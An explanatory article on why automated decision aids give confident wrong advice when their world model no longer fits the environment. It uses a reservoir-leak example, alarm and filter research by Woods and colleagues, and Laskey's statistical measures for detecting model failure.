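# Automated decision support with an invalid world model: why it responds wrongly and what designers propose

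## What a decision aid's world model is and how it becomes invalid

A decision aid is an automated system that selects information, assesses a situation, recommends an action or carries one out for a human user. Examples include flight-deck automation, hospital alerting software and the tools engineers use to monitor computer networks. Every decision aid has a world model, which consists of the variables, relations and possible situations that its processing relies on. Designers may write this model as rules, or a learning algorithm may fit it to past data. Either way, the model necessarily leaves out most of the world.

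The world model is invalid when the environment no longer matches its assumptions. The decision aid can then give wrong advice even when its sensors read correctly and its software runs as its programmers intended.

### From sensor to advice

In this invented example, a decision aid monitors a town's reservoir. One electric pump fills the reservoir, one metered pipe carries water to the town, and a gauge measures the water level. A healthy pump delivers 100 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 60. The reservoir has a surface area of 500 square metres, so the remaining 40 cubic metres raise the level by 8 centimetres an hour. The operator wants early warning that the pump is wearing out.

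*Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes automation as a chain. The system first senses, which includes signal conditioning, filtering and alarm thresholds. Its logic then checks conditions, starts a task and runs it, and finally the system acts on the world. Filtering is important enough to this subject to be a separate step, which makes the sequence sense, filter, assess, act.

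The reservoir aid senses the water level, the flow through the outlet pipe and whether the pump is on. This choice of sensors already reflects the aid's world model, because the designers assumed that water enters only through the pump and leaves only through the metered pipe. Under that assumption, a moisture detector in the ground beside the reservoir would be a waste of money.

The relevance filter determines which data a decision aid passes on, shows or gives weight to, and which it drops. Here the filter averages the level over an hour to smooth out ripples, and drops every reading taken while the pump is off. Those readings are irrelevant within the model because a stopped pump provides no information about its wear.

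To assess the pump, the program adds the outlet flow to the volume that the rise in level represents:

pump output = outlet flow + surface area × rise per hour

For a healthy pump this gives 60 + 500 × 0.08 = 100. If the result falls below 85 per cent of the rated output, the aid classes the pump as worn. The model contains only two situations, a healthy pump and a worn one.

In the last step, the aid advises starting the standby pump and calling a mechanic. A version with more authority would start the pump without approval. This step also uses the world model, as an assumption about what the action will achieve.

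A crack opens in the reservoir floor and lets out 20 cubic metres an hour. The level now rises by only 4 centimetres an hour, so the program computes a pump output of 60 + 500 × 0.04 = 80 cubic metres an hour, and the aid advises starting the standby pump. The operator starts it. With 200 cubic metres an hour coming in, the level rises by 24 centimetres an hour, and the computed output of the two pumps is 180. That is 90 per cent of their rated 200, so the warning clears. The problem looks solved to the operator, but water is still leaking into the ground under the reservoir.

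The aid did receive data that could have exposed the crack. While the pump was off, the level fell faster than the metered outflow could explain, but the filter discarded the data from those hours. What a reading means depends on other readings, earlier events and the observer's goals, which researchers call context sensitivity. The filter's treatment of these readings was fixed in advance, so it could not take that context into account.

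A situation missing from the model can do as much harm as a missing measurement. *Human Says No*, a book about people who follow digital technology too far, recounts the false alarm faced by the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov in 1983. An early-warning satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off a rare high-altitude cloud formation over North Dakota, and the system classified it as a missile launch. The model had never covered this case, so it was incomplete rather than out of date, but the difference hardly matters to the person who has to act on the warning.

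### The right action for the wrong world

The aid in the example gave advice that would have been sound for a reservoir without a crack. David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who has long studied how people and automation work together, describes this kind of failure in his December 2025 slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. He writes that a literal-minded agent "can't tell if its model of the world" matches its real surroundings. It does the "right" thing for its model, "but it is actually in a different world", and the effects can be harmful. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), an article he wrote with Sidney Dekker, describes the failure in nearly the same words.

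A diagram in the slides shows the automation's model and activities, the change in the world, and the person's model of both, with a possible mismatch between each. The reservoir operator who sees that the warning has cleared and goes home also has an invalid model.

Woods traces the warning to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1950, when Wiener first published *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The revised 1954 text only partly supports this. Wiener calls a decision-making machine "completely literal-minded", but he applies the phrase to machines that cannot learn, and his worry is about purposes. He writes that people should not let such a machine decide their conduct unless they have examined the laws of its action and know that it will act on principles they accept. He illustrates this with the story of the monkey's paw, in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as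 compensation for his son's death. In the reservoir example, Wiener's danger would be an aid that keeps the water level high, as its owners asked, by draining the next village's wells, which it could do even with a perfect model of the water. Woods is warning about an aid that has an acceptable goal but a false model of the reservoir.

A closer precedent for Woods's idea appears a few pages earlier in the same chapter, where Wiener quotes at length from a review of his earlier book *Cybernetics*. The review, by the Dominican friar Père Dubarle, appeared in *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagines a machine that collects data on production, markets and opinion and computes the best political decision. He doubts that its predictions could stay stable, because human affairs resemble a game whose rules are incompletely defined and change with time, partly in response to the situations the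 game produces and the players' reactions. His example is the Gallup Poll's failure in the 1948 American election. Wiener takes up part of this idea when he writes that the machine's great weakness is that it cannot yet account for the vast range of probability in human situations. So Woods's sentence is better read as a development of several remarks in that chapter than as a report of what Wiener meant by "literal-minded".

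People also can't compare their picture of the world directly with the world itself, but they can often get evidence of things their first picture left out. The reservoir operator, for example, can walk round the outside wall and find wet ground.

### Faults that look the same

An invalid model is one of several things that can make an aid give wrong advice, and from the control room they may be impossible to separate. Each row of the table below ends in the same computed output of 80 cubic metres an hour, and so in the same warning. (Flows are in cubic metres an hour, the rise in centimetres an hour and the area in square metres.)

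| What has happened | Real pump output | Recorded rise | Recorded outlet flow | Area in the program | Computed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pump is worn, and the advice is right | 80 | 4 | 60 | 500 | 80 |
| A noisy level reading | 100 | 4 (really 8) | 60 | 500 | 80 |
| A broken outlet meter | 100 | 8 | 40 (really 60) | 500 | 80 |
| A programming error | 100 | 8 | 60 | 250 (really 500) | 80 |
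| A crack in the floor | 100 | 4 | 60 | 500 | 80 |

In the last row every recorded number is true. What is false is the equation, which has no term for leakage.

The usual checks work on the other faults. Noise tends to disappear when the operator waits for more readings. An operator can find a broken meter by comparing it with a second one, and a programmer who compares the code with the design will find the wrong area. These checks don't reveal the crack, because the meters are accurate and the code matches the design. To find it, somebody has to look at something that the model left out.

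Van Paassen and colleagues similarly distinguish "basic failure" from "design-induced failure". Basic failure covers breakdowns in acquiring, transforming or transmitting data and in moving the machinery. They find that it most often comes from failing sensors and actuators. Errors in the calculation itself are rare. They cite Qantas flight 72, on which some data travelled through the aircraft's electronics under the wrong label, and the resulting errors were too brief for the validation checks to catch. In design-induced failure, the equipment works as programmed and wired but still fails the people it should support, for instance because the designers did not foresee the context. When a door plug failed on a Boeing 737 MAX, a device opened the flight-deck door in response to the loss of cabin pressure, as intended, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

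Some failures involve both a bad sensor and a bad model, although the table separates the two. Van Paassen and colleagues also describe the original version of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that lowered the nose near a stall. It checked whether the reading for the angle at which the wing meets the air was high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. When all three conditions held, it commanded 8.5 seconds of nose-down trim, and it repeated the command for as long as they held. If the angle sensor fails, the first fault is in the sensor, but the software's assumption that a high reading means a high angle also becomes false. Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person who watches the same signal from take-off and sees the aircraft accelerate and climb normally. That person would conclude that the sensor had failed, a possibility MCAS could not represent.

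These distinctions are of little use to operators in the moment. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that operators regard any loss of function or erratic behaviour as a failure of the automation, even though an engineer may argue that sensors are not part of the automation proper. Woods lists findings from a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues (2025). The cues available to flight crews could be ambiguous, unreliable or too few for them to diagnose what the automation was doing wrong, and a flood of alerts could hide the cues that mattered. Because something had already gone wrong in all eighteen cases, they establish that crews can face this confusion but not how often it happens.

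Identifying the cause of a failure is hard even afterwards. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz reviewed reports of about 450 dives by Sentry, an underwater research robot. They assigned each failure a hardware, software, environmental or human cause and recorded whether it was constant or intermittent. Two language models made the first pass and agreed on 264 of 387 categorisations, or 68 per cent, and the researchers settled the rest by hand. This agreement rate is a loose measure of how hard causes are to identify, because some of the disagreement was over whether a dive had failed at all, since a robot can stray from its plan and still finish the mission. The overall distribution of causes was also much the same with either model.

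Their scheme has no separate category for an invalid world model, because the problem is a mismatch between software and its surroundings, and someone who must choose one cause could defensibly pick either. On one Sentry dive, a methane sensor on the recovery hook created uneven drag, and the robot strayed from its survey lines above 0.6 metres per second. Nothing in the report suggests that a part had broken. The control settings probably suited a vehicle without the extra sensor, which is consistent with the operators' remedy of a lower speed limit on later surveys.

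### How environments change

A nonstationary environment is one whose statistical regularities or causal relations change over time. An environment is stationary for a decision aid's purposes if P(*x*, *y*), the joint probability of the aid's inputs *x* and the outcome *y* that matters to its user, is the same at every date. Much theory assumes something similar. *Prediction in Projection* (Garland, 2018) studies a forecasting technique that reconstructs a system's hidden dynamics from a series of single measurements, and notes that the technique's mathematical guarantee holds only for an infinitely long, noise-free observation of one dynamical system. The guarantee therefore does not cover a system that turns into a different one halfway through the record.

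The most difficult case for a decision aid is concept shift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. P(*y* | *x*) changes, though P(*x*) may stay the same. Suppose the town's pump has worn out several times, each time producing a rise of 4 centimetres with an outlet flow of 60, and a repair has always fixed the problem. After the crack opens, the same combination appears, but a repair does nothing. If the inputs also keep their old frequencies and order, no calculation on those inputs alone can reveal the shift.

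The pace of a change affects what an operator can notice. A crack that opens in one afternoon leaves a step in the level record, which the operator may be able to match with an earth tremor or a contractor's digger. But the advice is wrong from the first hour, and there are no data yet to build a better model from.

Gradual change leaves no such mark. If the leak grows by 2 cubic metres an hour each month, and the aid re-estimates the pump's normal output every month from the readings that its filter kept, the estimate falls from 100 to 98 to 96. Each month's figure stays well above 85 per cent of the previous one, so no warning appears, and after ten months the aid treats 80 as normal. Wiener reserved the word "literal-minded" for machines that do not learn, but this aid misses the leak because it learns.

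When a change is recurring, the old model becomes right again each time the change ends. If a farm draws 20 cubic metres an hour through a forgotten unmetered pipe every summer, the aid's equation is false in July and true in October. An aid that relearned its normal value over the summer will still use 80 in the autumn, so it will give no warning about a pump that has actually worn down to 80.

A system is brittle if its performance drops sharply just outside the conditions its designers built it for. The reservoir aid is brittle to some changes but not others. If the true surface area is 2 per cent smaller than the program's figure, the computed output of a healthy pump changes by less than one cubic metre an hour and the advice stays the same. But a modest unmetered loss turns useful advice into advice that feeds a leak.

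A model is unlikely to go wrong in some surroundings. Van Paassen and colleagues borrow the engineer Kim Vicente's distinction between closed systems, whose few interactions with the outside world engineers can define and measure, and open ones. A lift is a closed system because it runs in a shaft that people keep clear and stops at a fixed number of floors. The reservoir also seemed closed until its floor cracked. A car in street traffic is an open system, and because its surroundings are poorly defined and always changing, its designers must rely on the scenarios they can imagine.

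There are several kinds of evidence about how such failures arise and what can prevent them. Conceptual and formal analysis can show why a failure must follow from stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Accident reports describe real failures in detail, but they give no failure rates because investigators start work only after something has gone wrong. Observers of systems in daily use can count alerts and responses, though they seldom control what else changes. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, usually in a simplified task. Engineering tests and design research can show that a remedy works against the disturbances its builders thought to include.

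## Conceptual analysis: why a fixed relevance filter removes data that later matters

The reservoir aid lost the readings that would have exposed the crack because its designers had decided in advance which readings could matter. More careful designers might have kept the readings from the hours when the pump was off and dropped something else. In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) argue that deciding this in advance is itself the weakness. They wrote the report for the United States Air Force, whose intelligence analysts could no longer read every message that might bear on a question. They drew on earlier studies of shuttle mission control, flight decks, nuclear control rooms and operating theatres.

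People who miss something important in a control room have often had the data available. When lightning struck the Apollo 12 spacecraft, all the alarm lights came on, and one controller found that they didn't help explain what had gone wrong. An operator at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979, would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. Someone has to pick out the few readings that matter, and engineers have often tried to automate that job.

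### Why no reading has a fixed importance

Woods and his co-authors define information as a relation between the data, the part of the world the data refer to, and the observer's expectations, intentions and interests. In their plainest example, an identically worded message that a valve is closed means different things in different contexts. To an operator who knows nothing else, it gives the state of one valve. If the valve should be open in the present mode of operation, the message is evidence of a misaligned component. It could also mean that the plant has lost one route for filling a tank or, if that route is in use, that the tank's supply is failing now. If the plant has another route, or the tank doesn't matter at the moment, the operator can ignore the message.

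The operator's reasoning also changes what a signal means. During normal running, an alarm is a sign that something has started to go wrong. The same alarm during a repair may mean that the operator misdiagnosed the fault, because the plant is not responding as it should.

The 1997 civil war in Zaire is an example from outside engineering. Many reports contained the same basic fact, that a town had fallen to the rebels. The fall of Lubumbashi mattered because of the region's minerals, and the fall of Kasindi mattered because it meant Ugandan allies had crossed the border. The fall of Kisangani showed that the rebels could fight government forces effectively. A program with one fixed priority for "town falls" would have given all three reports the same priority.

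The argument against fixed filters can be set out in four steps:

1. What an item signifies depends on other data, on past and possible events, and on what the observer is trying to do.
2. A fixed filter keeps or drops an item by a rule that its designers chose before they could know these things.
3. The filter therefore treats the item in the same way in two situations where it signifies different things.
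4. If the rule drops the item, it also drops it in the situation where the item matters.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which Woods and colleagues support with cases. One is a nuclear accident scenario that is difficult because the critical piece of data is usually unimportant. They give the scenario a single sentence and do not say which piece of data it is, so it illustrates the claim but adds little evidence for it.

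Another case is Laurent Kabila, an opposition figure who unexpectedly became leader of the rebels in Zaire. Earlier reports about him would have looked minor. Once he led the rebellion, his old ties to the leaders of Uganda and Rwanda, from when they were all rebels, helped explain his rise and the later course of the war.

The third case comes from a history of the Apollo programme by Murray and Cox. Shortly before the Apollo 11 mission, controllers learned of a set of computer alarms that could appear on the astronauts' displays. An alarm might have a trivial cause or require the crew to abandon the landing, and even a single alarm number could mean many different things. The controllers wrote themselves little rules, under which they would not worry if a certain alarm happened once, or if it kept happening while the other indicators were fine. Other alarms were serious even if they happened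 once. During the descent to the moon, an astronaut announced "1202", and mission control first replied by asking what a 1202 was.

These cases are not equally strong evidence against fixed filters. An analyst who had ignored the early reports about Kabila but kept them on file could have looked them up when news of his fame prompted a search. A nuclear operator may get no such prompt, and may have only minutes. The Apollo rules even offer some support for fixed filters, since people wrote them in advance and took context into account. The argument is therefore strongest against rules that filter each item without regard to context. It weakens as designers write more context into the rules, but they still have to foresee which context will matter.

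### Four shortcuts that avoid the problem

Designers have mostly tried to work around context sensitivity, using what Woods and his co-authors call "finesses". They grant that a finesse can make a problem small enough for experienced people to manage. But it leaves the cause of the difficulty in place, and they report that all four finesses had minimal success in alarm systems.

The simplest shortcut is to show less data. In the 1980s, some screen design guidelines limited the share of the screen that could be lit, and one put the best figure at 18 per cent of the pixels. But some of the data the designer removes will be relevant in some situations. These data usually move to another screen, so the operator has to remember that they exist and look for them through what the report calls a keyhole.

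A pixel count is also a poor measure of how hard a display is to read. The psychologist Max Wertheimer said that from his window he could in theory count 327 shades of brightness and colour, but he saw a house, trees and sky. Extra marks can make a display clearer if they group the data into things that people recognise.

A second shortcut is to give each item a fixed priority. Designers sort the data into two or three levels and make the top level the most prominent, so they have to rank very different kinds of data on one scale for all occasions. Developers who defend this method point out that users can call up the lower levels, but Woods and his co-authors answer that users must first recognise that a hidden item might be relevant. Even if the reservoir operator could have opened the readings from the pump-off hours, the cleared warning gave no reason to do so.

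The third shortcut leaves the choice to a software agent, which either follows its users' instructions or learns rules by watching them work. This only moves the problem into the machine, because the agent still needs some way to take context into account. It also gives people another source of messages to deal with, often when they are least able to handle them.

Attempts in the mid-1980s to build programs that diagnosed faults in running processes showed how hard it is for a machine to pick out significant findings. Until then, people had chosen the findings and typed them in. When engineers connected the programs to live sensors, the programs applied their full diagnostic reasoning to every change in the data and immediately fell behind. The engineers had to add a front end that selected the changes worth diagnosing. The front end needed a model of the influences acting on the process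 so that it could detect changes the model did not predict, as well as expected changes that failed to happen.

In 1990, Woods, Pople and Roth described a program with this kind of structure in *The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance*. They built it to imitate nuclear operators in an emergency, not to advise them. It tracks the state of a simulated plant, detects unexpected behaviour, forms hypotheses about whatever remains unexplained and then forms an intention to act. In one test, a steam generator tube ruptured, the plant lost its outside power supply and a seal broke. They ran this accident once with refined knowledge in the program and once with naive knowledge. They report that changes to the program's knowledge, and to the complexity of the incident, produced plausible changes in its behaviour. The same plant data can lead such a program to different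 conclusions, depending on the model it starts with.

A front end that looks for unexpected changes improves on a fixed list, but it can still miss a change that its model explains wrongly. Suppose the reservoir aid had one. With two healthy pumps running, the level should rise by (200 − 60) / 500 metres an hour, which is 28 centimetres. The gauge shows a rise of only 24, a shortfall that the front end should report. But the aid has already classed the first pump as worn, with an output of 80. With one worn pump and one healthy one, the expected rise is (180 − 60) / 500 metres, or 24 centimetres. This matches the gauge, so the front end detects nothing unexpected.

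Readings from the hours when both pumps are off would distinguish the crack from pump wear. With the pumps stopped and the town drawing 60 cubic metres an hour, the level should fall by 12 centimetres an hour. With the crack it falls by 16, and wear in a stopped pump cannot explain the difference. The front end could detect this only if the relevance filter had kept those readings.

In the last of the four shortcuts, a search program counts the words in each document and treats the counts as a sign of what the document is about. Woods and his co-authors object that words and concepts rarely match one to one. "Ariane" is a rocket and also a person's name, while "failed", "exploded" and "was destroyed" may all describe the same launch. People who used such programs often could not tell how the program had ranked the documents, and important ones might sit far down a long list. Many preferred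 to sort by date or source, because they knew what that order meant.

Some programs placed documents on a map according to their wording. Reducing many dimensions to two can put unrelated documents side by side, and readers then mistakenly assume that they are related.

### Highlighting and discarding

All approaches to data overload select data. A designer can highlight some data and leave the rest in view, or show only some data and filter out the rest. Woods and his co-authors prefer highlighting because people need to stay sensitive to data they have not selected. Otherwise they cannot shift their attention when circumstances change, or recover when they have been looking in the wrong place.

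Human vision works somewhat like this. The eye sees detail only in a small central area, but the blurred surroundings help a person know where to look next. Woods and his co-authors suggest imagining a walk in goggles that leave only a few degrees of vision. The wearer would see what was straight ahead clearly but would have trouble getting around.

One example of people finding what matters involves a printout from a radio telescope in Ohio. It had 50 columns, one for each radio channel, and every 12 seconds the computer printed one character per channel for the strength of the signal above the background. A blank meant zero, the digits 1 to 9 stood for themselves, and the letters A to Z stood for 10 to 35. In August 1977 the astronomer Jerry Ehman noticed the sequence 6, E, Q, U, J, 5 in one column and wrote "Wow!" in the margin. The signal, which never recurred, had risen to 30 times the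 background level and fallen away again, as it would if a fixed source in the sky had passed through the telescope's beam.

The format simplified the data considerably but kept every channel in its place, so an experienced reader could see the shape of the signal against a mostly quiet background. This is reasonably good evidence for showing data in context, but weaker evidence against filters, because a program that reported only values above 5 would also have caught most of the sequence.

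Highlighting also requires somebody to choose what to highlight, and that choice depends on context just as much as the choice of what to delete. The other items stay on the screen, so an operator can still notice them, but a tired operator with forty other readings to watch may miss a pale number in the corner. No screen can hold ten thousand intelligence reports, so at that scale even a designer who prefers highlighting has to hide most of the material.

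### Every reasoner has to filter

Nobody can attend to everything, so some filtering is necessary even though what is relevant depends on context. Woods and colleagues accept this and write that every finite reasoner, whether a person, a machine or a team, has to work to find what is significant.

In a shorter paper, also titled *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, Woods, Patterson and colleagues (2002) observe more directly that filters and priority lists rest on models of what matters, and that these models tend to be static. A more sophisticated model may do better, but in any non-trivial setting it remains approximate, so any machine problem solver is potentially brittle. They add that this is "not an argument against using machine processing", and that people are brittle too. They advise giving machines jobs in which an error does less harm. For example, a program might sort documents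 by date, source and keyword, and leave the overall judgement of relevance to the analyst.

The argument shows that a fixed filter will sometimes be wrong, but not how often, and it doesn't compare the filter with a person who faces the same data unaided. The cases are also viewed in hindsight. Presumably many minor politicians, unlike Kabila, stayed minor, and an analyst who followed all of them closely would have had little time for anything else. Woods and his co-authors themselves warn that hindsight makes the relevant data look obvious and hides the work of finding them.

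An invented example shows why the rate matters. Suppose a control panel has room for one more reading. Reading A saves £1 on every shift. Reading B saves £500, but on only one shift in a thousand, so it saves an average of 50p a shift. The designer is right to choose A, even though that choice costs £499 on one shift in a thousand.

Now suppose the plant ages and the fault that B reveals starts to occur once in a hundred shifts. B is now worth £5 a shift, so it should replace A, but a fixed filter will keep A on the panel. The filter was sensible before the plant aged, even though it left out B, but it now rests on an invalid world model. Woods and his co-authors make a similar distinction. Some data, like the nuclear reading, are usually unimportant but critical in a particular situation, while others, like the early reports about Kabila, become important only after new events have changed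 the context. If the fault is merely rare, the designer may do best to leave the panel alone, but a change in how often it occurs is a reason to revise the panel, provided that somebody finds out about the change.

The remedy Woods and his co-authors favour is also open to their own objection. They want displays that organise data around a model of how the process works, so that people can see relations and departures from what they expect. They admit that such displays have a "right" model problem, since users have to know whether the model suits the situation. A display built around the reservoir aid's equation would show the leak as lost pump output, as the aid does. They also note that experts who face uncertain data and serious consequences tend to go back to the raw data, which is a good reason to keep it available.

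The severity of the problem depends on what people are monitoring. Machines obey known physical laws, so engineers can define normal ranges for many readings, though with some difficulty. Limits are only rough guides in surgery, where a worrying value for one patient may be ordinary for another. In intelligence work, analysts may disagree about what counts as abnormal, and the people under observation may change their behaviour or try to deceive the analysts.

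### When a fixed filter is good enough

Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems*, tries to describe the conditions under which a surveillance system can run with few people. Schaffner, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, proposes an "understanding-to-data ratio", modelled on the signal-to-noise ratio of an antenna. Understanding is high when the question is narrow. Whether there is a vehicle at a certain place is a much narrower question than what is going on there. The data term grows with the amount and variety of data the system collects.

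A high ratio favours automation, and it occurs when a system has a few clear questions to answer, collects a few specific types of signal and works in a limited setting. Schaffner's main example is a defence system that launches interceptors at incoming missiles based on a few radar returns. His example of a low ratio is a drone that films different parts of the world for analysts who cannot define in advance what they hope to see. Collecting more data therefore makes automation harder unless it also makes the question clearer, contrary to what many "big data" enthusiasts assume.

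Schaffner works through the idea with three ways of protecting a house:

- A guard can start work with only a vague instruction to keep an eye on things. The guard can mention that a car stood across the street from ten until two, or let a builder in.
- Video cameras need a more exact question. An alert for delivered parcels sounds simple, but first the owner has to decide whether parcels will come to the front door, the side door or the mailbox, and put a camera at each. An alert for any movement is easier to set up, but then a person has to sort through the pictures.
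- Switches on doors and windows answer very few questions, and they answer them well enough to call the emergency services automatically. The owner defines the problem by choosing where to fit them.

This helps to explain why some fixed filters work well, such as a window switch that ignores cars in the street. But the ratio has no agreed unit because, as Schaffner concedes, understanding is hard to define or measure. A designer can use the ratio to rank the guard, the cameras and the switches, but not to decide how high it needs to be.

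The ratio also describes an operation at only one time. The reservoir aid had one narrow question, three types of measurement and a limited setting, so its ratio would have looked excellent on the day of installation. The crack changed the setting, but the operator could not see a change in any of these. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983 also came from a system with a narrow question and few types of signal. Narrowness reduces the number of situations a designer has to foresee, but it does not protect against the ones the designer missed.

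Some of Schaffner's claims about AI are now dated. He wrote that computers could not deal with factors that are hard to quantify, and that AI would not be able to make sense of human actions in open-ended settings for the foreseeable future. He dismissed predictions of great advances within ten or twenty years as no better than those of the 1950s. He described AI as a search through a rigidly defined space of possibilities, which fits older programs much better than systems trained on large collections of text and images. The advice to define the question before automating the answer doesn't depend on those forecasts.

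### Language models as relevance filters

Woods and his co-authors were also describing the machines of their day when they called people the only known system that can pick out what is interesting when that depends on context. Language models weaken this claim because they interpret each word using the words around it. They can generally tell the Ariane rocket from a woman called Ariane, and recognise that "failed" and "exploded" refer to the same launch. A user can also describe the present situation and ask which of fifty reports are relevant to it. The complaint about word counts therefore doesn't apply to language models, and the complaint about fixed priority levels only partly applies.

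The rest of the argument still applies to a language model, which can use only the context from its training and the material supplied to it. If the reservoir aid's filter has already deleted the pump-off readings, the model receives the same numbers whether the floor is cracked or the pump is worn. It might suggest a leak as one possibility, which the original aid could not do, but it could not tell from those numbers which explanation was true. Access to the full record would help if the model had some reason to look there, which is the difficulty Woods and his co-authors raised about users and hidden data.

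A model's training can also leave it out of date. A model trained only on texts from before the rebellion in Zaire would have learned to treat Kabila as a minor figure. A current news report in its input could correct this. Without one, its ranking would still reflect the old situation, and might look reasonable to an analyst who shared the same assumption. The model could generate reasons for its ranking, but these need not describe the calculation that produced it.

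Experiments are needed to show how often language models detect that their assumptions are out of date, and the answer may differ between models. The conceptual argument suggests that in a fair test, the evidence of change should look unimportant under the old assumptions, and the instructions should not mention that anything may have changed. If the prompt announces the change, the test measures only whether the model can use a correction that someone else has found.

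## Formal analysis: what thresholds, pattern matching and surprise measures can detect

A relevance filter can remove evidence of a change, but often some gets through. Designers want the aid to warn its user when the remaining data no longer fit the model. How well such a warning can work is partly a mathematical question, and much of it can be answered with simple invented cases.

### Near-certainty about a fault that isn't there

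Suppose an aid reads one sensor, and its model contains only two conditions. Readings average 0 in the normal condition and 4 in a fault, and each reading has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in both conditions. Faults are rare, so the designers set the prior probability of a fault at 1 per cent.

A third condition that nobody foresaw now arises, and the next five readings average 2.5. The aid works out how much better a fault explains the readings than the normal condition does. For one reading *x*, this likelihood ratio is

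exp(−(*x* − 4)²/2) / exp(−*x*²/2) = exp(4*x* − 8)

The ratios of independent readings multiply, so their exponents add. Five readings with an average of 2.5 give an exponent of 5 × (4 × 2.5 − 8) = 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,026. The prior odds of a fault are 1 to 99, so the new odds are 22,026/99, or about 222 to 1. The aid therefore reports that the probability of a fault is about 99.6 per cent.

The readings fit a fault badly. The average of five readings has a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.447. The observed average is 1.5, or 3.35 standard errors, below the value for a fault, and a real fault would produce an average that low only about once in 2,500 cases. But the normal condition fits even worse, because the observed average is 5.6 standard errors from its value. Bayes's rule divides all the probability between the explanations in the model, so a poor explanation can get nearly all of it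 when the only alternative is worse.

Collecting more data makes the problem worse. If ten readings average 2.5, the exponent is 20, and the calculated chance that there is no fault falls to about one in five million. Meanwhile, the gap between that average and the value expected from a real fault grows to 4.7 standard errors. An operator who sees only the probability of a fault will probably take its rise as confirmation.

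### Laskey's measures of model failure

Kathryn Laskey, a systems engineer at George Mason University, worked on this problem in the early 1990s. *Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 2013), which went online much later, uses the statistician Leonard Savage's term "small world" for the restricted set of possibilities that a model covers. The sensor aid's small world contains a normal condition and a fault. Laskey's examples include a medical program that confidently misdiagnoses a patient whose disease is missing from its model, and a threat-assessment system misled by interference that puts "ghost targets" on a radar screen.

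Every small world depends on background assumptions. Let ε be the small prior probability that they are false. Let Pₐ(*x*) be the probability of the observed data under the model, and P₀(*x*) their probability when the assumptions fail. Then ε′, the probability of model failure given the data, satisfies

ε′/(1 − ε′) = ε/(1 − ε) × P₀(*x*)/Pₐ(*x*)

Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000 and the unforeseen condition produces readings around 2.5. The five readings are then about 27,600 times as probable under that condition as under the model, and the probability of model failure rises from 0.1 to 96.5 per cent. Laskey points out that the formula is difficult to use, because a designer who could write down P₀ would already have revised the model.

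She proposes a substitute called a "straw model", a simple alternative that the designer fixes in advance. Nobody has to believe it, but it should fit better than the main model when the main model fails. Her index of surprise compares the two:

cₛ = log₂(Pₛ(*x*)/Pₐ(*x*))

If the main model is right, the probability that cₛ exceeds a limit *K* is less than 2⁻ᴷ. This is because, for every data set above the limit, the straw model's probability is more than 2ᴷ times the main model's. The straw model's probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the main model's probabilities for those data sets must add up to less than 2⁻ᴷ.

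For the sensor, a designer might choose a straw model in which the average is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10. This model gives the observed average a probability density of 1/20, or 0.05. The main model gives it 0.0000323, nearly all of it from the fault condition. The ratio is about 1,550, so cₛ is 10.6. With a limit of 10, the aid would give an alert here, and its false-alarm rate would be below 1 in 1,024. Its display could then show a 99.6 per cent probability of a fault and a warning that neither condition fits.

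The choice of straw model matters a great deal. Laskey discusses a measure by Jensen and colleagues (1990) in which the straw model treats all the items of evidence as independent:

cⱼ = log₂(P(*x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₖ)/P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ))

Evidence with a common cause should occur in characteristic combinations. If treating the readings as independent explains them better than the model does, the combination may not belong to any condition in the model. Sensor readings of 0 and 4 give a conflict measure cⱼ of 4.9, because neither condition readily produces both. But if all five readings are exactly 2.5, cⱼ is −7.3, which indicates no conflict because the readings agree perfectly with one another. The measure doesn't test whether they fit the model.

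The sign of cⱼ is also a poor indicator that the model is wrong. Laskey constructs a small table of probabilities in which a correct model gives a positive cⱼ 55 per cent of the time, though these positive values are tiny. Large values are more informative because the 2⁻ᴷ limit applies to them.

Laskey also suggests attaching "rebuttals" to parts of a model, each stating a condition under which that part doesn't apply. One for the reservoir aid would be that water is leaving by an unmetered route. Representing a rebuttal for every variable doubles the number of variables in the model, so she offers an approximation in which a true rebuttal cuts a variable off from its usual causes. Writing rebuttals makes designers state their assumptions, but specific rebuttals cover only the failures somebody thought of. She also allows a general rebuttal, which doesn't specify why the part fails.

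A high index does not prove that the model has failed, because rare events within the model also produce improbable data. Laskey advises looking for an independent observation that the rare explanation predicts. For example, if a worn bearing should run hot, a high temperature supports wear and will typically lower the index. The index can also miss a model failure. In the case of the cracked reservoir, the readings that the filter kept matched those from a worn pump, so they would have given the same index as real wear.

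Laskey's paper contains a theorem and small examples but no trial on a working system. The theorem limits false alarms when the model is right, but it does not guarantee an alarm when the model is wrong.

### What thresholds detect, and when

A threshold alert is simpler than a comparison of models, but it can be slow. If the sensor's true value starts at 0 and drifts upwards by 0.1 an hour, it takes 30 hours to reach an alert limit of 3, ignoring noise.

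A cumulative-sum test adds up small deviations and can respond sooner. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) cites Ewan Page's 1954 article on continuous inspection, the origin of the test. Each hour the program calculates

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + reading − reference value)

With a reference value of 0.5, the sum stays at 0 for the first five hours, then grows by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. It reaches 4.5 at hour 14 and 5.5 at hour 15, which exceeds a limit of 5. The reading at that point is 1.5, half the simple threshold.

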